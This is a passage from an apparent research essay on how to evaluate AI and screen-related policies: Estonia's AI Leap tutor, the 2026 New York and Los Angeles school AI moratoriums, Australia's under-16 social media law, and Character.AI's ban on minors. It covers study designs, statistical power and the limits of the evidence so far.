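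The evidence published so far is mostly opinion. In a survey by the publishers and their trade association, more than 75 percent of teachers who actively used the textbooks found them useful, according to Financial News' *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes"* (2025). Teachers who disliked the software had probably stopped using it, so the figure would exclude them. A Korean meta-analysis, *STEM 영역 디지털교과서 활용 효과에 대한 메타분석* (2026), found an average gain of 0.26 SD in 25 studies of digital textbooks in science, mathematics and computing. But the studies date back as far as 2000 and cover ordinary digital textbooks, so they provide little evidence about the AI versions.

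### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia's programme has lasted longer and is still growing. AI Leap, or TI-Hüpe in Estonian, is a foundation that the government and private donors set up in 2025. It is named after Tiger Leap, which brought computers and the internet to Estonian schools in the 1990s. Apolitical's *AI Leap* puts the first year's budget at €4 million, half from the education ministry and half from private donors, including the telecoms company Telia.

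The main tool is a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI and the University of Tartu adapted to guide pupils towards an answer instead of giving it. A pupil who asks about the chemical properties of metals might first have to say what she already knows about them, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*. Teachers get the premium versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

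Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025) described a plan to give about 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 access on 1 September 2025. Teachers started then, but schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in lessons until parliament changed the law in December. Most pupils got the app only in late January 2026. About 900 had tried it earlier in a pilot, which ran in ten schools from mid-October to mid-December, according to Plantera's *AI in education starts with a question, not an answer*. A study that dated exposure from the official launch would therefore count most pupils as having the app nearly five months before they got it, much as misremembered dates distorted the studies of phone bans.

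In autumn 2026 the programme expanded to 10,000 new tenth-graders and 28,000 vocational pupils, according to AI Leap's *For whom and when*. Basic schools, which teach grades 1 to 9, also joined, but only their teachers get tools and training. Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) reports that their pupils still can't use the app.

Researchers at Tartu and Stanford are evaluating the programme with OpenAI, which is helping to evaluate its own product. Jaan Aru, who presented the plans for the study, told a committee of the Estonian Academy of Sciences (Eesti Teaduste Akadeemia, 2025) that the ideal would be to assign schools at random to get the app or not, but that this was impossible for political and ethical reasons. The researchers would instead track pupils' results over the school year and analyse their conversations with the app for signs of changes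 in motivation and reflection.

Apolitical and OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) both mention a randomized trial but do not say what it assigns at random. The trial may compare versions of the app, or give some pupils access slightly earlier than others. Comparing versions could help improve the app but could not show how pupils would have done without it. Apolitical expected findings in 2026, but a presentation by the foundation, TI-Hüpe (2026), schedules interim results for the 2026–27 school year and the main results for a year later.

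OpenAI has reported results from a separate trial of study mode, a ChatGPT feature that also guides users instead of just answering. More than 300 college students prepared for two exams, some using study mode and others using ordinary online sources without AI. The study mode group scored about 15 percent higher in microeconomics, but the difference in neuroscience was not distinguishable from zero. The study sessions lasted only about 40 minutes.

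### A comparison group that already uses chatbots

In Estonia, 154 of 156 upper-secondary schools joined in the first year, so there are almost no schools outside the programme for comparison. Twelfth-graders did not get the app that year, but they were taught by the same trained teachers and were preparing for different exams. Vocational pupils had to wait a year, but their schools had only recently moved to a four-year course with many more general subjects, according to Õpetajate Leht. This change could affect their progress regardless of AI.

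Free chatbots are a bigger problem because they contaminate the control group by giving AI to pupils who are supposed to be without it. *Student engagement with AI tools in learning* (2025) reports the results of a Tallinn University survey of 15,631 pupils in 2024, before AI Leap existed. In that survey, 90 percent of upper-secondary pupils and 74 percent of those in grades 6 to 9 said they used AI for learning.

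Because so few pupils use no AI, phased entry cannot show how AI affects learning compared with no AI. At best, it can show whether a tutor that asks questions is better than the free chatbots pupils would otherwise use. That comparison is still useful, since the Turkish trial found that guided hints avoided most of the harm of an unrestricted chatbot. But finding little difference between the two would not mean that AI is harmless.

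Low use of the official app makes even this question hard to answer. According to TI-Hüpe, 19,674 pupils had been invited to the app as of May 2026, 12,417 had opened an account, and 5,705 (29 percent of those invited) used it that month. In a small survey of 182 pupils, some complained that the app asked too many questions and that ordinary ChatGPT was better.

If the app raised its monthly users' scores by 0.10 SD compared with free chatbots, the average effect of access would be 0.10 × 0.29, or 0.029 SD. By the usual standards, detecting that effect would take about 37,000 pupils, even in a lottery that assigned pupils individually, and the first phase had about 20,000. Adjusting for earlier exam scores could roughly halve the number needed, but assigning whole schools would raise it again.

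Use also differed between schools. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026) describes 33 interviews with pupils and teachers at five schools. At some of these schools, people did not know how to create an account. Such schools probably differ from the others in ways that also affect learning, so they may not be a good control group.

South Korea now has a similar problem, because schools that never adopted an AI textbook may well have had AI in their classrooms by 2026. *6 out of 10 teachers use generative AI* (Financial News, 2026) reports a survey of 1,659 Korean teachers in which 63 percent used generative AI in their lessons and assessments.

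### What a ministry could do at launch

A ministry could avoid many of these problems cheaply by planning the evaluation before the launch. The most useful step is to choose by lottery which schools start first. In a trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economists' experiments, a lottery determines which schools get an AI "curiosity tool" in February or March 2026 and which get it in September, after the final tests. The schools must use it in class for 15 to 60 minutes a week for three months, and the researchers monitor whether they do. This avoids the low use that weakened the Tennessee trial and would weaken a study of the Estonian app.

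A lottery that decides when each school joins should also be easier to defend than one that permanently excludes some schools, although it may not satisfy everyone who objected in Estonia. All Estonian pupils had to wait for the law to change anyway, but nearly all of them waited equally long, so nobody learned anything from the delay.

A staggered rollout meant to measure long-run effects has to delay the later schools long enough for some of their pupils to leave without getting the app. If half of Estonia's schools had given pupils the app in January 2026 and the other half in September 2027, pupils who were in grade 11 at the later schools in January 2026 would have left before their schools got it. Researchers could then have compared them with pupils from the early schools for years, even after every school had the app.

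If a lottery is politically impossible, the ministry could publish a rule for ranking schools by their share of poor pupils and funding the neediest first until the money runs out. It could then compare schools just above and below the cut-off, as in the Romanian voucher study. This design needs many schools near the cut-off, so it would suit South Korea, which has nearly 12,000 schools, much better than Estonia. Phasing in the programme would also have helped with the budget, since the Korean subscriptions were expected to cost 336 billion won in 2025, rising to more than 1 trillion in 2028.

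Pupils in the comparison schools can still use free chatbots, whether schools are assigned by lottery or by rule. The ministry could start with younger pupils, who use chatbots less, although a survey cited in the Tallinn study found that two-thirds of Estonian pupils in grades 3 to 9 had used generative AI in the past month. The ministry should at least ask pupils in both groups about all their AI use, before the launch and every year afterwards. The same questionnaire could cover friendships and loneliness, because a programme that supplies AI tutors may also change how much pupils use AI companions.

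The ministry also needs to link usage logs to exam records, including exams from before the launch. For most purposes it needs to know only who used the tool, when and for how long, not the text of pupils' conversations. For an official tool, logs would avoid the doubtful starting dates that weakened the Chinese study. But logs are easy to lose, and the minutes of the Estonian academy's October 2025 meeting record a warning that AI Leap's data might be deleted before anyone had stored them, because the foundation had limited capacity and nobody had settled who could legally keep them.

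## The 2026 AI moratoriums in New York City and Los Angeles schools

While Estonia was expanding its national AI programme, the two largest school districts in the United States announced restrictions on pupils' use of generative AI on 2 September 2026. New York City's moratorium temporarily bans it for pupils from 2-K (classes for two-year-olds) to grade 8. Los Angeles has blocked it on district devices for pupils in every grade. Both rules apply to the 2026–27 school year, so researchers still have time to plan a study before the spring tests.

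New York's moratorium covers nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the city's enrolment, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). High schools can still use AI in career courses and in five approved pilots, which can include at most 50,000 pupils and five classes per school. Pupils in one mathematics pilot can use Edia, a step-by-step coaching program, for only up to 20 minutes a week. The city bars companion chatbots in every grade. It also blocks ChatGPT, Claude and similar services in every grade, according to *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026). Pupils with disabilities and those learning English can keep the tools they need.

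In Los Angeles, only pupils aged 13 and over could previously use approved AI tools, and they first had to complete a lesson on digital citizenship, according to K-12 Dive. Filtering software now stops an estimated 378,000 pupils from opening AI tools on the district's laptops and tablets (Dale, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*). Pupils can still use AI on their own devices, unless they sign in with a district profile. The announcement surprised even members of the school board. LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (9 October 2026) reports mixed reactions to the restrictions from experts and pupils.

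Both districts have banned AI chatbots before. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022, within weeks of its release, and New York blocked it in January 2023. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland followed. By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" ChatGPT, and by August Los Angeles was considering a more permissive policy. Those bans would make a poor natural experiment because they ended within months and were limited in scope. New York's, for example, covered only ChatGPT on school devices and networks. Given how quickly those policies changed, researchers should probably record exactly when each new rule changes.

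### Comparing grades, years and districts

New York's rule lends itself to a triple difference, the design that could compare grades and regions in South Korea. Researchers would compare grades 7 and 8, which the moratorium covers, with grades 9 and 10, which have looser rules. They would measure how the gap between these groups changed after the moratorium, then make the same comparison in similar districts without one. The first day of school was 10 September, according to PoliticsNY's *AI gets a timeout* (2026), so tests in spring 2026 fall before the moratorium and tests in spring 2027 fall near the end of its first year. Here is an example with invented scores:

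| | Spring 2026 | Spring 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, grades 7–8 | 500 | 503 | +3 |
| New York, grades 9–10 | 520 | 519 | -1 |
| Other districts, grades 7–8 | 505 | 507 | +2 |
| Other districts, grades 9–10 | 523 | 523 | 0 |

New York's younger pupils gained 3 points. Using the change in their scores removes the effect of anything permanent, such as the city's poverty rate, but not of anything new in 2026–27. Suppose a flu outbreak closed all of New York's schools for a week and lowered scores equally in every grade. Older pupils' scores fell by 1 point, and subtracting that change from the younger pupils' gain removes the outbreak's effect and gives 3 − (−1) = 4 points.

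Those 4 points could still reflect a national change that affected the two age groups differently. For example, a new chatbot might have become popular with high-school pupils across the country and lowered their scores. In the other districts, which had no moratorium, younger pupils gained 2 points more than older ones. Subtracting those 2 points from the 4 leaves an estimated gain of 2 points from the moratorium. Researchers who compared only the younger pupils in New York with those elsewhere would have estimated a gain of 1 point.

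The same calculation as a regression, in simplified notation, is:

score(g, d, t) = β × M(g, d, t) + α(g, d) + δ(d, t) + γ(g, t) + ε(g, d, t)

M is 1 for grades 7 and 8 in New York in 2026–27 and 0 otherwise, and β is the estimated effect. α(g, d) is the permanent level of grade group g in district d. δ(d, t) captures anything that affects a whole district in year t, such as the flu outbreak, and γ(g, t) captures anything that affects one grade group in every district, such as the new chatbot. Only changes specific to New York's younger pupils in 2026–27 can still bias β. The estimate is therefore unbiased only if, without the moratorium, the gap between younger and older pupils would have changed by the same amount in New York as elsewhere.

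The campaign that led to the moratorium could violate this assumption. Hidalgo credits parents with forcing the policy, and the same parents may have started restricting AI at home. The subtraction removes the effect of parents' worries only if those worries affected high school students as much as younger children.

Finding suitable test scores would also be difficult. Federal law requires states to test reading and mathematics every year from grade 3 to grade 8, but only once in high school, so many pupils in grades 9 and 10 have no comparable scores. States also set different tests, and the big-city districts that resemble New York City are in other states. Other districts in New York State use the same tests but are far smaller. Surveys of sleep, friendship or well-being would be easier to compare, because researchers can ask both age groups the same questions in every district.

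### Older pupils have restrictions too

New York also limits what pupils in grades 9 and 10 can use, so they are not an unrestricted comparison group. Suppose the share of pupils using generative AI at school falls from 40 to 5 percent in grades 7 and 8, and from 50 to 30 percent in grades 9 and 10. These are falls of 35 and 20 percentage points, a difference of only 15. If AI affects all pupils equally, the triple difference would capture 15/35, or about 43 percent, of the moratorium's effect on younger pupils.

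Researchers need figures for AI use to make this correction, and may not get them. New York City officials admitted that they had little hard data on AI use in the city's 1,600 schools, and declined to release the results of a survey on it, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026). Leaving out high schools with pilots would not solve the problem, because schools apply to join the pilots, and those that do may already be more enthusiastic about AI.

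The Los Angeles block covers every grade, but the district's earlier age limit offers another comparison. In 2025–26, pupils who had just turned 13 could use approved AI tools at school, while slightly younger classmates could not. Children can also officially open accounts with several popular chatbots at 13, so a jump in outcomes at that age would not by itself show an effect of school access. The block ended school access for pupils aged 13 and over but left the companies' age limits in place. If outcomes jumped at 13 before the block and the jump shrank afterwards, school access would be a likely explanation. The jump might be too small to detect, because children who have just turned 13 have had access for only a few weeks.

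### Screen-time limits in the same grades

The most serious threat to the New York comparison is a second policy that began at the same time as the moratorium. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* sets out new limits on pupils' individual use of screens in class. It allows no individual screen use up to grade 2, recommends a daily maximum of 30 minutes for grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes for middle school, and sets no limit for high school. These limits apply to the same grades in the same district as the moratorium, so none of the subtractions can separate the two policies' effects.

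In the example, the 2-point gain could combine a 3-point gain from less screen time with a 1-point loss from removing a good AI tutor. The city would then credit the AI moratorium with raising scores, even though the moratorium had lowered them.

Los Angeles has a similar problem, though its timetable might help. The Miami Herald described a draft plan to ban devices for the youngest pupils from the start of the school year and phase in limits for older pupils over the year. If some grades lost AI in September but had no new screen-time limits until spring, researchers could use those grades' autumn results to study the effect of the AI block alone.

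Another approach is to compare schools that used different amounts of AI before the moratorium. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues faced a similar problem in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, which studied how Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT affected share prices. They could not reliably estimate how the whole Italian market would have performed without the ban, so they compared firms with more and less exposure to it. In New York, 222 schools use Amira, a digital reading tutor whose AI components the city said it would turn off. Researchers could compare reading scores in those schools with scores in similar schools that never had Amira, since both have the same limits on screen time.

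The Florida phone study used the same approach, comparing high-use and low-use schools. The approach has two weaknesses here. Schools that bought Amira may have had more pupils who were struggling to read. The screen-time limits may also have reduced device use more in those schools, if their pupils used to spend longer on devices. Records of device use from before September 2026 would help researchers find schools where screen time fell by the same amount but only some pupils lost an AI tutor.

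### Getting around a ban

Like the phone bans, the AI moratoriums don't stop pupils from using the technology at home. Los Angeles has no way to prevent home use, and Chalkbeat found little in New York's new guidance about AI use outside school. New York's rule on AI companions applies to every grade, so researchers can't compare grades under the rule with grades exempt from it.

The rules may not fully remove AI from schools either. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) describes turning off generative AI across a district as very difficult and perhaps impossible. New York has not announced a clear way to enforce its moratorium, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to carry it out.

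When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, people quickly looked for ways around the ban. The country's data protection authority imposed the block on 1 April over privacy concerns and lifted it about four weeks later. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the activity of about 8,000 software developers in Italy, France and Austria on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50 percent in the first two business days after the block and then recovered.

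During the first week, Italians searched much more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can disguise a user's location. Use of Tor bridges, a harder-to-block way of browsing anonymously, rose by about 9 percent. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that developers had probably lost time looking for ways around the ban before finding them, but they had no record of which developers used these tools. The 50 percent figure applies only to the likelihood of releasing a new version of some software, among developers who listed an employer or other organisation. The other measures of output did not change significantly.

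The same researchers' later version did not reproduce this result. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used data on more than 36,000 developers, added Spain as a comparison country and measured output more broadly. It found no significant overall effect on output in the first four working days, apart from a fall in the number of developers closing "issues" (reported bugs and other tasks). Less experienced developers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two days, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code.

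In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about the same ban. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for four months and found that productivity fell by 6.4 percent when Italians lost access to ChatGPT. The drop was largest among inexperienced developers, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to judge software development, which involves repeated rounds of design, coding and testing. They also concluded that VPNs and other chatbots had little effect on their estimates. If so, many developers must have gone without ChatGPT, and the rise in VPN searches shows only that some people tried to evade the ban.

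American pupils don't even need a VPN to get around the moratoriums, because the rules don't cover their own phones. The Italian studies also show how much an estimate can depend on the choice of outcome and period. Researchers studying New York could reduce this problem by publishing their choices before the spring 2027 results arrive. Allcott and colleagues published theirs in advance for their study of phone pouches.

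### When grade 8 pupils reach grade 9

One school year is a small part of a childhood, and the first year of a new rule may be unusual, as it was with phone bans. New York could extend the moratorium after its advisory coalition of teachers, parents, pupils and others reports in April 2027. Even if it does, pupils now in grade 8 will no longer be covered when they start high school in September. The grade 9 comparison group will then consist largely of pupils who have just spent a year under the moratorium. If that year had a lasting effect, comparing grade 8 with grade 9 would underestimate that effect.

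Researchers can avoid this by following year groups instead of grades. The table shows how long each group would spend under the moratorium if the city kept it for three years:

| Grade in 2026–27 | Years under the moratorium | School year in grade 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 2027–28 |
| 8 | 1 | 2028–29 |
| 7 | 2 | 2029–30 |
| 6 | 3 | 2030–31 |

Like Gentzkow and Shapiro's comparison of children who had television for different numbers of preschool years, this would show whether effects build up. Researchers would test each group in grade 10 and compare it with the same year group in other districts. If New York ends the moratorium after one year, pupils in grades 6, 7 and 8 will all have had a single year of it, and the study could compare only the effects of having it at different ages.

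### One treated district

New York has so many pupils that a conventional analysis would make almost any result look precise. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 50 points and each of the eight averages in the triple difference comes from 100,000 pupils. If pupils' scores were independent of one another, the standard error of the estimate would be the square root of 8 × 50² ÷ 100,000, or about 0.45 points. A gain of 2 points would be more than four times its standard error and highly significant.

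But pupils in one city are not independent. A teachers' strike or a new mathematics curriculum in New York's middle schools could shift all the younger pupils' scores together, and testing more of them would not average it out. Suppose that, in an ordinary year, events like these change the gap between younger and older pupils by different amounts in different districts, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If researchers compare New York with 39 other districts, the standard error is:

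√(2² × (1 + 1/39) + 0.45²) ≈ 2.1 points

The estimated gain of 2 points is now smaller than its standard error. An effect would have to be about 6 points, or 0.12 SD, for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. That is well above the average gain in exam results after English schools banned phones.

Researchers usually account for shared events by clustering standard errors, which allows for similarities among pupils in the same district. This works badly when only one district is treated. The regression attributes New York's entire departure from the usual pattern to the moratorium, which leaves no way to estimate how much New York's scores vary for other reasons. The Italian research has the same weakness. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) clustered by developer, although all the developers affected by the ban were in one country. Anything else that happened in Italy that week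 could have affected thousands of them at once.

A better method is to run placebo comparisons. Researchers pretend that one of the other 39 districts introduced New York's policy, calculate its triple difference against the remaining districts without moratoriums, and repeat this for each of the 39. Suppose New York's estimate is a gain of 2 points, and 12 of the placebo estimates are at least that large in either direction. Counting New York, 13 of the 40 estimates are that large, so the p-value is 13/40, or 0.33, and the gain is unremarkable. If New York's estimate were the largest of all 40, the p-value would be 1/40, or 0.025.

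With only 19 comparison districts, a placebo test across districts can't give a p-value below 1/20, or 0.05, which limits how strong the evidence can be. Kreitmeir and Raschky had three comparison countries in their 2024 study, so a placebo test across countries couldn't have given a p-value below 0.25. They did use placebo dates, pretending that the ban had begun shortly before the real study period or a year earlier, and found no similar pattern. Researchers could do the same in New York by pretending that the moratorium began in 2024 or 2025, which would show how much the gap between its grades normally changes.

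Differences in district size complicate the placebo test, because average scores vary more from year to year in small districts. Including small districts could make a real effect in New York look like ordinary variation, but using only the largest districts leaves few comparisons. Los Angeles can't simply serve as a second treated district in the same analysis, since its block also covers grades 9 and 10. Some of the remaining large districts may also adopt moratoriums soon. For example, candidates for Chicago's school board are backing a pledge that calls for three years without generative AI in the city's schools, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

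## Age limits: Australia's social media law and Character.AI's ban on minors

Age limits on products are the most promising source of evidence on AI companions because they apply in the evenings and at weekends, unlike school rules, and because families do not choose when they start, though children find ways around both kinds of restriction. Character.AI, a platform where people talk to AI characters, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations in November 2025. About two weeks later, Australia introduced an age limit for social media accounts, and researchers are measuring its effects much more carefully than those of Character.AI's ban.

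### Australia's law and its first results

Since 10 December 2025, social media platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. When the law took effect, the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, considered ten platforms to be covered, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Children and parents face no penalties.

Researchers began collecting data before the law started. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) describes a survey in November and December 2025 of 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and a parent of each. A follow-up in March and April 2026 included 1,021 of the children, and eSafety planned further rounds after six, 12 and 24 months, the last in late 2027. eSafety's *Social media age restrictions evaluation* also describes plans to track smartphone use in families that agree and to analyse linked data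 on education and health. Tracking should avoid the errors in children's own estimates of their screen time.

After three months, most children were still using social media. Among the 803 who were under 16 at the follow-up, the share who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent. Account ownership fell further, from 52.4 to 42.1 percent, partly because about one child in ten no longer had an account but still used the platforms.

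Most children who still had their accounts kept them without complicated workarounds. Half said that a platform had never asked them to confirm their age, 37 percent said that their account listed them as 16 or older, and 18 percent said that an age check had got their age wrong. Only 7 percent mentioned a VPN.

Children's well-being, psychological distress, self-esteem and sleep did not change significantly. Children used messaging apps and online games more often, but used AI chatbots about as often as before. This is only weak evidence that they did not replace social media with AI companions, because the question also covered chatbots used for other purposes.

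The evaluation has so far compared the same children before and after the law, without a comparison group, so seasonal changes could be mistaken for effects of the law. For example, children reported doing homework more often at the follow-up, but eSafety points out that the first survey ran into the summer holidays. Well-being could also change with the school calendar. The analysis left out the 218 children who were 16 or older by the follow-up, although they could have served as a small comparison group because they went through the same months without the age limit. *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In*, by the evaluation's main academic partner, Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, calls the fall in account ownership real but partial and says it is too early to judge the policy.

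### Why a small change in use hides the effect

Even if giving up social media helped children, the three-month survey would have been very unlikely to detect it. Suppose that well-being improved by 0.10 SD among children who stopped. Use fell by 4.4 percentage points, so if the law affected nobody else, the average across all children would rise by:

0.10 × 0.044 = 0.0044 SD

If the correlation between a child's scores in the two surveys were 0.6, researchers would need to survey about 320,000 children twice to have a good chance of detecting this change.

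In principle, researchers can again recover the effect of use by dividing by the change in use (0.0044 ÷ 0.044 = 0.10 SD). But dividing by 0.044 multiplies every error by about 23. With 803 children and the same correlation, the average change in well-being has a margin of error of about 0.06 SD, which the division increases to about 1.4 SD. That is too wide to distinguish a huge benefit from a huge harm. The division also magnifies bias. If the time of year raised average well-being by just 0.02 SD, the estimated gain for each child who stopped would be 0.45 SD too high.

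A more effective law would largely solve this problem. If use fell from 86 to 40 percent, errors would only about double. A survey of 4,000 children would then have a margin of about 0.06 SD, small enough to distinguish a benefit of 0.10 SD from zero.

Researchers also have to decide which change to divide by. Dividing instead by the 10.3-point fall in account ownership would give an effect of 0.04 SD. Neither figure reflects reductions in time spent, such as a girl cutting her TikTok use from three hours a day to one. And because use tends to rise with age, a before-and-after comparison would miss any children who may have stayed off social media when they would otherwise have started.

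Spillovers also bias the calculation. The share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85 to 74 percent, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43 to 36 percent. A boy who never had an account may feel happier because fewer of his friends have one. Dividing by the change in use would wrongly count his improvement as part of the benefit to children who stopped.

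eSafety plans to compare children who kept their accounts with those who no longer have them. This would avoid the dilution but bring back selection, since children who kept their accounts may have been more attached to them. Errors in age checks look more like chance, but a 14-year-old who passes for 16 has probably gone through puberty earlier than her classmates, which may affect her mood whether or not she has an account.

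### Character.AI's ban

Character.AI announced its ban on 29 October 2025, while facing several lawsuits, including one over a teenager's suicide. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company first limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day and planned to keep lowering the limit before ending these chats by 25 November. Teenagers could still use the characters in other ways, such as making videos and stories.

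For research on AI companions, Character.AI's ban has a big advantage over a school rule or a broadband rollout because it removed one kind of conversation without changing children's phones, internet connections or other apps. Researchers could compare users just under and just over 18, or compare heavy and light users before and after the ban.

### Users just under and just over 18

When the ban took full effect, users just under 18 were supposed to lose their companions, while those just over 18 could keep them. A sharp difference in loneliness at age 18 could therefore show the effect of losing access. The Romanian voucher study used the same method of comparing people on either side of a cutoff.

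Unlike the Romanian families, teenagers know the cut-off. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes Character.AI's enforcement of its age rules as weak and says users could easily sign up with a false age. If researchers grouped people by the age on their accounts, they would misclassify the most determined 16-year-olds as adults.

The company's own estimates of age would not solve this. According to a report by The Verge, reproduced in techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, the company's new system judges age partly by the characters a person chooses to talk to. A 20-year-old who talks to characters popular with teenagers might lose access, while a 16-year-old with more adult tastes keeps it. Groups based on these estimates would differ in their interests as well as their access. Researchers should instead use real dates of birth from a survey or health records.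 Teenagers who gave the company a false age would then still be in the correct group, although they would shrink the difference in use between the groups.

That difference might still be very small. Suppose that 10 percent of 17-year-olds used Character.AI and the ban stopped four in ten of them. Use would fall by 4 percentage points across the age group, about the same as in Australia. Among people who used the platform before the ban, it would fall by 40 points. If stopping changed a user's loneliness by 0.10 SD, the average in this smaller group would change by 0.04 SD. Detecting that would take about 20,000 users, even if a lottery decided who was banned. The company could find that many in its records, but a university survey probably could not recruit them.

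Switching to other chatbots causes a different problem. If a 17-year-old moves her favourite character to another app, she still has an AI companion. Comparing her with an 18-year-old would show only the effect of losing Character.AI, which may be close to zero even if companions have large effects. Researchers would need to ask both age groups about every chatbot they use.

Other things also change at 18, since many people leave school or move away from home at about that age and other apps have adult-only features. As with the jump at 13 in Los Angeles, researchers could compare the jump at 18 before and after the ban. If 18-year-olds were 0.05 SD lonelier than 17-year-olds in 2024 and 0.08 SD lonelier in 2026, only the extra 0.03 SD could be due to the ban. This assumes that the part of the jump due to other causes stayed the same, which would be doubtful if other chatbot companies introduced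 their own limits at 18 in the meantime.

Even a perfect comparison of users just under and just over 18 would provide little evidence about long-run effects, because someone a month short of 18 when the ban began had to wait only a month. A 14-year-old faces four years without access, but researchers cannot reasonably compare her with an adult. They could instead follow year groups, as in New York, and interview each group at 19. Those born later would have gone without access for longer, but any national trend in loneliness would also affect the differences between groups.

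### Heavy and light users before and after

The other design compares heavy and light users, much as the Florida phone study compared high-use and low-use schools. The ban could cut use more for a teenager who talked to characters for three hours a day than for one who did so once a month. If companions made teenagers lonelier, loneliness should fall most among the heavy users.

The trouble is that people may use companions most when they are at their loneliest, and many would feel better a few months later anyway. Adult users can help to separate this recovery from the effect of the ban. In this invented example, higher scores mean more loneliness:

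| | October 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18, heavy users | 60 | 57 | -3 |
| Under 18, light users | 50 | 49 | -1 |
| Adults, heavy users | 58 | 54 | -4 |
| Adults, light users | 48 | 47 | -1 |

Loneliness fell by 2 points more for heavy users than for light users among under-18s, and by 3 points more among adults, who kept their companions. The triple difference is therefore −2 − (−3) = 1. If lonely teenagers would otherwise have recovered as fast as lonely adults, the ban left heavy users under 18 lonelier by 1 point than they would have been without it.

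This design avoids comparing people on either side of their 18th birthday, but it is more vulnerable to evasion. Heavy users have the strongest reasons to enter a false age or find another chatbot. If most of them did so, the ban might have reduced companion use more among moderate users than among heavy ones, and the comparison would be close to meaningless. Researchers could detect the problem from records of which users stopped, but they still would not know how the others would have fared if they had stopped.

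Dropout could also distort the result. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active Character.AI users and tried to survey them again about a year later. Only 439 took part, of whom 108 no longer used chatbots. The researchers adjusted statistically for the missing people, but such adjustments depend on assumptions about why they left. In a study of the ban, the teenagers who reacted worst to it might be the least willing to answer another survey about Character.AI. Their absence would make the ban look less harmful than it was.

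### How users reacted to losing a companion

No study seems to have used the cut-off at 18 yet. The closest is *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which lists 30 occasions between 2023 and 2026 when companies restricted, changed or shut down AI companions, including the Character.AI ban. For 19 of them, it uses text classifiers to measure distress in Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before to 14 days after, adjusting for trends in three other Reddit communities, such as one about films.

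After an average disruption, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by 10.1 percent, stress by 5.8 percent and suicidal thoughts by 11.5 percent. If 2 percent of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 2.2 percent would do so afterwards. The 95 percent interval for the change in the odds of suicidal thoughts runs from a fall of about 1 percent to a rise of about 25 percent. Stress seemed to fade at a rate that would return it to normal in about two weeks, though this estimate is also uncertain.

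These results pool 19 events, so they cannot show the effect of the ban on minors alone. They may also exaggerate the effect of a typical change, because Do and colleagues included most events only after finding evidence that users reacted badly. The people posting may also have changed. Some users might have posted on Reddit for the first time because their companion had disappeared, which would raise the share of distressed posts even if nobody else felt worse.

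Replika, another companion app, shows how large that change can be. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) studied 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit and found that the number of posts per day roughly quadrupled after the removal. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13 percent of posts) to 63 (0.65 percent).

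To check whether this was seasonal, the researchers looked at the same weeks of 2022, when the share of negative posts hardly changed. In 2023 it rose by 11 percentage points. It did not rise after a different Replika update later that year. These comparisons make it likely that the removal caused the reaction on Reddit, but De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their research cannot establish causation. The Replika users they surveyed separately were mostly adults, who may react differently to losing erotic role-play than 14-year-olds would to losing a chatbot friend.

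Replika later created a cut-off that could support a stronger study. In March 2023 the company let users restore their old companion if they had signed up before 1 February. People who joined just before or just after that date could not have known it would matter, so researchers with the company's records could compare the two groups. But these users had known their companions for only a few days when the feature disappeared, so researchers would learn little from their reactions about the loss of a long relationship.

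Teenagers' accounts suggest that some felt the Character.AI ban as a loss. One wrote on Reddit, "I cried over it for days", according to WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships*. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that users of several AI companions describe grief comparable to losing a person.

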